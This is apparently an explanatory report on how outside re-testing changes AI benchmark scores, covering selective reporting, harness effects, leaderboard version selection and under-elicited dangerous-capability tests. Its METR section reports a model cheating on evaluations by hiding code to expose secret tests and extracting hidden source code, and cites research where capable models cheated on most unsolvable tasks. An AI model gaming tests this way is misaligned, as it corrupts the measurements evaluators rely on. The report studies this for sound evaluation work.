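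Some selective reporting could have escaped detection in these estimates. With this much variation between runs, publishing the best of ten would inflate a score by 2 to 3 points, which is within the confidence interval for the seven models. The observed average of 1.1 points is close to what developers would get by publishing the best of two or three. A slightly better prompt could have the same effect. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers) on gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It did not find these differences statistically significant and saw similar variation when it kept the implementation the same.

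Epoch's score may also be too low. Its grading program gives no credit unless the model states its answer in the required form. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% under this rule, below the 25% that guessing would earn. If a model gets answers right but doesn't put them in that form, its published score will look inflated compared with Epoch's. Epoch acknowledges that it can't detect a systematic bias in its own method from this comparison.

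Epoch AI's comparison also included only each developer's best-performing model. This left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% and Epoch measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. Comparing all of a developer's released models might reveal more such gaps.

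GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to repeat, because the evaluator only has to present short questions with four options and doesn't have to configure a harness with tools. By 2026 it had become less useful for detecting inflated scores. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could overstate that result by at most 3.7 points.

Small mathematics tests have more room for improvement but are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three such tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by more than 3 points. An outsider who runs AIME once has little chance of telling whether a developer's score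 is inflated.

### How often anyone repeats an evaluation

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study but compares scores less carefully. It assembled public evaluation results into a single database, which in June 2026 held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of these pairs only one party had reported a score.

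Most of the results in the database come from outsiders, so the 98.2% figure is not the share of developers' claims that went unchecked. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 27 and others reported 186. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks for AI agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 0.8% figure offers limited reassurance, because the database draws on published results and can't include safety tests that developers keep private.

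Direct checks of developers' scores are rarer than the main figure suggests. Only 180 combinations, fewer than four in a thousand, had results from both the developer and an outsider. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, is one of the better covered benchmarks. At least two organisations had reported scores for 166 of its 401 models, but only 12 had scores from both the developer and an outsider. Most repeated evaluations therefore compare one outsider's results with another's.

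Organisations that scored the same model by the same measure often got different results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of such scores and flagged 94 of them (52%) because the highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the scale apart, or more than 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. None of the eight gaps in Epoch's comparison would exceed that threshold.

The study also reports that scores diverged for only 7.2% of the combinations reported by more than one party. This is much lower than the 52% figure, but the two have different denominators. There are roughly 900 multi-party combinations, but only 181 groups contained comparable scores, so most of the 900 probably had nothing to compare and were counted as agreeing. One reason is that organisations use different measures. For example, the database records one research group's MMLU-Pro results under a separate measure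 from plain accuracy, so it does not compare them with anyone's plain accuracy scores. The 52% figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores diverge.

### Why so many scores diverge

The 5% threshold does not account for chance variation, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. They apply the same limit to a test with 30 questions and one with several thousand. On a 30-question test, a difference of two correct answers is 6.7 points, enough to trigger the flag. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the software tests described earlier, two evaluators using the same setup would differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. With five evaluators, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would exceed 5 points about 39% of the time. The database is therefore more likely to flag a model as more organisations test it, even if they all use the same setup.

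When evaluators use different subsets of a test, their results also differ by chance, and this error can be larger than the number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error for one set of DROP results to 1.34 points, from 0.44 under the simple formula. A threshold that accounted for the test's size and structure would flag some of the 94 groups and clear others.

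Near the top of the scale, the fixed threshold can miss important differences. If one evaluator reports that a model gets 4% of answers wrong and another reports 8%, the second has found twice as many errors, but the 4-point gap is too small to trigger the flag.

Chance can't explain the largest gaps. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think a difference in setup is the likely cause. Epoch found that the harness alone can move a coding score by 11 to 15 points, which makes this explanation plausible, especially for tests of AI agents. The database is meant to show which settings differed, but it can include only those that evaluators publish. It lacks the temperature for 94% of results and the limit on answer length for 96%. For AI agents, it lacks the evaluation plan and the limits on the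 test for every result.

Some gaps may come from errors in the database. Organisations write the names of models and benchmarks in different ways, and software has to decide which names refer to the same thing. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names by hand, the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, the database may show a disagreement between evaluators who ran different tests. If it splits one benchmark in two, a repeated evaluation looks like two separate ones, which makes the 98.2% figure too high. One 41-point gap on MMLU-Pro is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", but Meta gave that name to several models of very different sizes, and the two evaluators may have tested different ones.

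These problems make 52% a poor estimate of how often outside testing changes a developer's result. The study does not report how many of the 94 groups include a score from the developer, or whether developers' scores were higher than the others. It is better evidence that a reader who finds two scores for the same model often can't tell why they differ.

Developers are more responsible for this than outsiders. For the 180 combinations with results from both, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, compared with 16.6% in the outsiders' entries. The database may understate what developers disclose, because a developer can describe its settings in a document that the software didn't read. Outsiders also documented their settings badly, and a score with unknown settings is not a good standard for judging a developer's.

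### Outside evaluation in developers' own reports

Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, seldom include outside results when they announce a model. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports from the 64 eligible papers linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for such models. Eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%.

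In Türkoğlu's coding, outside evaluations appeared in four of the 14 reports from 2020 to 2023 and in four of the 26 from 2024 onwards. These figures give no sign that the practice is spreading, though they are too small to establish a decline. The category also covers more than outsiders repeating a company's benchmark tests. The report on Mistral 7B, for example, qualified because it mentioned an independent evaluation by human judges. Fewer than eight of the reports may therefore contain an outside check on a published score.

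Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed about outside evaluation in 93% of cases, and a program checked that their supporting quotations appeared in the reports, but no human had checked the coding. The sample also leaves out closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and open models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper. Türkoğlu considers these open models the least documented in the library, so a complete count might find an even lower share.

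One developer's score can also spread to other developers' reports. In 22 of the 40 reports, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports. If the original developer had published the best of several runs, its inflated score would reappear in competitors' tables and might look like independent confirmation. Developers reran all the competing models under a single setup in only eight reports. A developer that does this is an outside evaluator of its competitors' models, but it has an interest in giving them low scores.

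Only four of the reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread across runs, and all four date from before 2024. The rest give readers little help in judging how much chance affected the results. Training a large model more than once is very expensive, so Türkoğlu asks developers at least to state when a result comes from a single run. Repeating an evaluation costs far less. If developers published the number of evaluation runs and the result for each question, outsiders could use Miller's formula for shared questions to calculate the error of a gap between two results directly.

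Outsiders do test models after release, even though release reports lack outside results. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open model, and the Evaluation Cards database contains many such results. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one measure of ability, relies mostly on scores that do not come from developers' announcements. Epoch AI says it runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Most of those 14 are older tests of language and knowledge. When a model has scores from several settings, Epoch uses the highest, because it aims to measure the upper end of what the model can do. Outsiders can thus publish favourable results too, though Epoch states its rule and applies it to every developer.

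### Tests on new data in medicine

Rerunning a benchmark shows whether a developer reported its result accurately, but not whether the result will hold for new questions or users, since contamination (training on the test questions) raises the developer's score and the rerun score alike. Medical researchers address this problem with external validation, testing a predictive model on data from places or people that its developers did not use to build it.

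These comparisons usually measure performance by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The best-known example is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays (6,971) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12%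 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how the researchers scored the model. The 0.63 figure treats each hospital stay as one prediction. When they scored the model on predicting sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, near the bottom of Epic's range. They also defined sepsis differently from Epic. The test therefore changed both the measured performance and how readers could interpret the original figure. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, so the Michigan results describe an older version.

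Reviews of many models suggest that they often perform worse on new data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the original and external results of 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Performance fell for 70 of the 86 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21. If the changes were due only to chance, about half of the algorithms should have improved.

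An external validation usually uses different data and may also involve different people. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) followed 127 new models for predicting medical risks and found an external validation for only 32. Entirely different authors had validated 22 of those. The median AUC fell by 0.04 when at least one of the original authors took part in the validation and by 0.05 when none did.

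Most of the drop therefore appeared even when the original authors helped test their model. This suggests that the new patients mattered more than the new evaluators, although evaluators were not assigned to models at random. Teams without any of the original authors may have chosen models they doubted, or tested them on patients who differed more from the original patients. Models that nobody validated might also have performed better or worse than those in the comparison.

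A fall in AUC can't be converted into points on GPQA, and medical models and language models tend to do worse on new data for different reasons. A sepsis model can fail in a new hospital because the patients are older or because doctors order tests at different times. A language model is more likely to lose points on a new test because it had seen the old questions or because its developer had tuned the prompts to them. To detect either problem, the evaluator needs data that the developer did not have while building the system. Epoch's eight-model comparison used the same public questions as the developers, so it could show whether the scores were reported accurately but not whether they would hold on new questions.

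## Benchmark scores that outside testing changed

A close look at a single case can often show why two scores for one system differ, which an average over many models can't do. But individual cases are a poor guide to how often outside testing changes a score, because journalists are more likely to report a score that falls by more than half than one that holds up, and evaluators have most reason to recheck surprising results. The five cases below therefore over-represent disagreement. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, by contrast, found no significant gap for any of eight models.

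### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that the company could get over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, for example to reason for longer. Chen's spoken claim left out a lower score that, according to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included. That score matched the roughly 10% that Epoch AI measured in April 2025.

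Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public. It suggested that its score might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI had used a more powerful harness, allowed more test-time compute, or run a different part of the benchmark (180 problems from November 2024, against Epoch's 290 from February 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version was smaller in computing terms than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, likewise said that OpenAI had optimised the production model for speed and everyday use, and that this might lead to "disparities" on benchmarks.

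The change of problems can't explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If Epoch's set included all 180 of the earlier problems, and all 29 correct answers were among them, the public o3 would still have solved only 16% of the problems on which OpenAI claimed 25%. The model, the harness or the computing budget must have made a difference too. Someone would have to run the December version under Epoch's conditions, or the public version under OpenAI's, to separate the effect of the model from that of the testing conditions.

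OpenAI's access to most of the solutions made the 25% score harder to trust. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the benchmark. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this promise, and they couldn't easily repeat the test because Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The drop to 10% does not suggest that it did, because the public o3 came from the same company with the same access, and training on the problems could have raised both scores. A developer can also benefit from access without training on the problems, by choosing the prompts and tools that work best on them.

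Epoch's result gave customers useful information about how well the o3 available to them would perform. It neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's claim about what a costlier version could do in its own laboratory. The practical stakes were also small by then, because two cheaper OpenAI models, o3-mini-high and o4-mini, already outperformed the public o3 on FrontierMath.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

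In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside evaluator, produced two conflicting scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model scores well if it completes the levels in few actions compared with human players. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of the benchmark with 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score and another of 62.7%, both on games that the Foundation does not publish.

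The two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
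|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning-effort setting did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than its best result in the Standard harness, at a lower cost. Selection also raised the reported score slightly, since the 99.9% is the best of six results that average 98.3%. The 98.6% in OpenAI's advance draft matches the result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting before publication.

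Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because ARC Prize gives every model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it, which any developer can use through OpenAI's programming interface. Many reports mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW acknowledges it had also printed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness.

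The same caution applies to comparisons with people, because ARC Prize used the Provider Adapter when it found that Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who cites this finding and says Astra has essentially reached human parity on the benchmark. The Foundation nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), partly because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

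### Whether outsiders should use a standard harness

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness five weeks before Astra's release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored below 1%, which led OpenAI to examine Sol's attempts the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's poor performance to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

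OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text produced. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. These results are weak evidence by themselves because OpenAI ran the tests itself and anyone can practise on the games. ARC Prize's results for Astra are stronger evidence of a large harness effect because an outsider obtained them on unpublished games.

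OpenAI had made the general argument in its May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations. If a harness leaves out a feature that a model needs for a task, the score understates what the model can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when the claim is about capability. It also says that evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with more effort. This is a sound objection to reading 7.8% as the limit of Sol's ability, because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products provide that access.

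ARC Prize argues that a standard harness makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models, because every model works under the same conditions. It also argues that a minimal harness exposes weaknesses that extra software would hide, such as a failure to decide what is worth remembering. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with such a harness.

Results from custom harnesses support the first argument. On the standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, less than half of Astra's score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with it. If the vendor's claim is right, both models can score almost 100% with the right harness, and readers could not tell from those scores that Astra is much better at the games without help.

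OpenAI accepts standard harnesses for comparisons and cites METR's time-horizon tests as a good use of them. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it retested models so that old and new scores would not be mixed. For coding tests, OpenAI suggests that evaluators use Codex CLI, the open-source version of its coding agent, as a common harness. It also asks them to run OpenAI's models through Codex at least once as a baseline. That baseline is reasonable for OpenAI's models, but Codex is less obviously neutral in a comparison with rivals because OpenAI develops its models and Codex together.

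ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. This is the best answer to the dispute for evaluators that can afford it, but the twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000. An evaluator that can afford only one harness has to choose between comparing models and finding the most that one model can do.

### Llama 4 and The Leaderboard Illusion

LMArena is a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the customary scale,

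*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))*

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of votes against its rival, while a lead of 11 points gives it 52%.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and publicised its strong performance on the LMArena leaderboard. The model listed there was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

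LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder found that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away. LMArena changed its policies in response.

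Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers choose which versions to enter in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In data they collected between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. A developer could see how each version scored, publish the best and withdraw the rest, which is the selective reporting described earlier for repeated runs.

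Singh and colleagues and LMArena (now called Arena) disagree about how much choosing the best of several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose true scores averaged 1200. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures can't hold for the same spread of scores, because testing more versions can only increase the expected gain. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the simulation therefore measured nothing about the real leaderboard. It estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

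Arena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would look about 14 points too good on average. But the versions developers test do differ, and the best of them has a real advantage with Arena's voters that new votes will not remove.

Arena regards such an advantage as a real improvement and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if the developer releases the winning version and voters reward what users need. Neither condition clearly held for Llama 4. Meta offered a different model for download from the one that scored well, and it had tuned the high-scoring one to please voters in short conversations.

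Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the researchers' point that a developer can benefit from noise by withdrawing the lower score. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059. If the published margins are 95% intervals, this gap is a little over twice its standard error, so luck is less likely to explain it.

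Developers can also train on the requests that users send to private versions. When the researchers entered three versions instead of one, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that such training can help on similar requests, but not how much it would raise a score based on human votes.

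Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests. They disclosed this. Arena, which was defending its own product, said that any developer could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues replied, in effect, that few knew about the policy, since they found no private models from academic laboratories.

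Arena promised to state that all developers may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The label addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the changes fall short of the researchers' main recommendation to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Willison similarly complained about Arena's first response, arguing that unpublished scores would also help the public judge how well a developer builds models.

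### Cheating found in METR's transcripts

METR's corrections for reward hacking changed its own first estimates, because the developer had not published a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates one. METR runs an AI agent six times on each of over a hundred software tasks, and has timed skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

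METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review those runs before it publishes an estimate. This kind of review cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

After the review, METR had no usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some tasks, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

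| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have completed the task honestly. That is probably wrong for some tasks, so this rule tends to make the estimate too low. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for locating the 50% point, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

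The choice of estimate also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas either of the other estimates would put it far ahead of Opus. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and it considers all estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the final judgement was less independent of the developer than the test itself.

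The US standards agency NIST argues that, for measurement purposes, a solution counts as cheating whenever it defeats the evaluator's intention, whether or not the model understood the rules. Such a success may not carry over to real work, and counting it penalises models that solve the task as intended. These are good reasons not to count cheating as success, but they don't show that the model would have failed without cheating.

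Repairing the tasks avoids the problem. In January, METR (2026) had already changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to exploit, had confusing instructions or contained scoring errors, and then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. But stronger models may find new flaws as fast as evaluators repair old ones. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. METR adds that task wording and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate.

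### IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench Verified

Outsiders can also correct a score without running the model. At the start of 2026, IQuestLab reported that its coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 solved 81.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the 40-billion-parameter model had beaten much larger competitors and attracted a lot of attention within days.

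The benchmark consists of software faults that people have since repaired. IQuestLab's test environment contained each project's full history, including changes made after the fault was reported, so the model could look up the human solution. A developer known as Xeophon pointed this out on the social network X.

Xeophon and others could find the flaw because IQuestLab had published the records of what its model did during the test. In a Hacker News discussion between denysvitali, s-macke and sabareesh, one participant took this as a sign that the developer had made an honest mistake. That seems reasonable, since a developer that knew about the cheating would have had little reason to publish the evidence.

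IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a score of 76.2%, according to AiCybr's review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*. AiCybr attributes the fault to outdated software images that IQuestLab had used to set up the test. IQuestLab kept the lower figure in its March 2026 *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*. The correction means 26 fewer solutions on 500 problems. That drop is about twice the typical difference between two runs for the noisiest set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, so luck probably doesn't explain it. Both scores came from IQuestLab, so an outsider would have to run the corrected test to confirm the 76.2%.

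The flaw was avoidable. In late 2025, NIST had described agents searching project histories for SWE-bench solutions. NIST also reported a similar leak through the web. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked access to a site that hosts many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch guards against both problems by deleting every change made after the original fault report and giving the model no network access during the test.

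## Outside tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, mainly to show that the models lack them. They choose tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do and treat a low score as a sign of safety. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it explained its tests of autonomous research by saying that a model that fails most of a varied set of difficult tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research greatly.

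A missing tool or a small budget in a dangerous-capability test makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. The developer may have little reason to look for such faults. Outside testing is most useful when it produces a higher score than the developer's own test.

A difference of a few points matters most when a result is close to the threshold at which the developer would act. Anthropic published several thresholds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside the results.

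| Test | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 23% solved | 50% |
| Removing near-duplicates from a data file | 4 of 30 trials succeeded (13%) | 20% |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in |
| Quality of people's bioweapons plans with the model's help, relative to plans without it | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |

Two more successes in the 30 data-cleaning trials would have brought the model to the threshold. Its virology score was already too high to rule out the danger, so Anthropic had to rely on its other biological tests. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need stronger safeguards, but that there was a substantial probability the next model would need them.

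### METR's higher score on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a calculation or repairing a damaged model. A reference solution given to the model at the start scores 0, and a human expert's solution scores 1. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24.

METR had already tested the previous model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same tasks. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that model scored 0.51 in METR's test and 0.21 in Anthropic's. This gap of 0.30 was ten times the difference between the two models' scores.

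The cause of the gap is less clear. Anthropic wrote that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, but did not say how large the effect was or which score was closer to the model's best performance. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, its author acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it.

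METR's paper on RE-Bench often reports the best of several runs within a total time limit, while Anthropic reported an average. If the 0.51 is a best-of-several figure, choosing the best run explains part of the gap. Chance may also have contributed, since Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times and scores varied a good deal between trials.

The two scores therefore show that the result depended heavily on the test procedure, but they don't show that METR got the model to perform 0.30 better. METR's score also fell short of the only standard Anthropic gave for this test, the expert's score of 1. But readers who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought the model was much further from expert performance than METR did. Anthropic could have prevented this by reporting METR's earlier score and explaining the difference.

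### How many attempts should count

AI Lab Watch also reports that Google DeepMind changed its own result on its only test of AI research ability. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, with the model given one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

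1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a 10% success rate can probably be raised much further with little effort. AI Lab Watch criticises Anthropic for later giving its models only one attempt on research tasks. Anthropic did allow Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 30 attempts at most of its hacking challenges.

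Allowing several attempts makes sense for hacking, because a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked and can often try again. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs $200 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $4,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

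AI Lab Watch calls its examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" because developers disclose too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show how large the error can be in a bad case, but not how common such cases are.

### Google's re-test of Meta's hacking benchmark

In the best-documented example, Meta released CyberSecEval 2 in 2024, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. All the language models Meta tested did badly. Meta concluded that such models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state.

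Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard. Its prompt gave the model the full text of a program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format, without written reasoning. Human security researchers work by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. Glazunov and Brand therefore built a harness called Naptime, in which a model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. A model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt, and a program checked whether its solution worked.

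The researchers first repeated Meta's procedure and got scores similar to Meta's. They then ran the same tests in Naptime, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo improved the most.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score on | Meta's published result | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
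| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, repaired tasks | None | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

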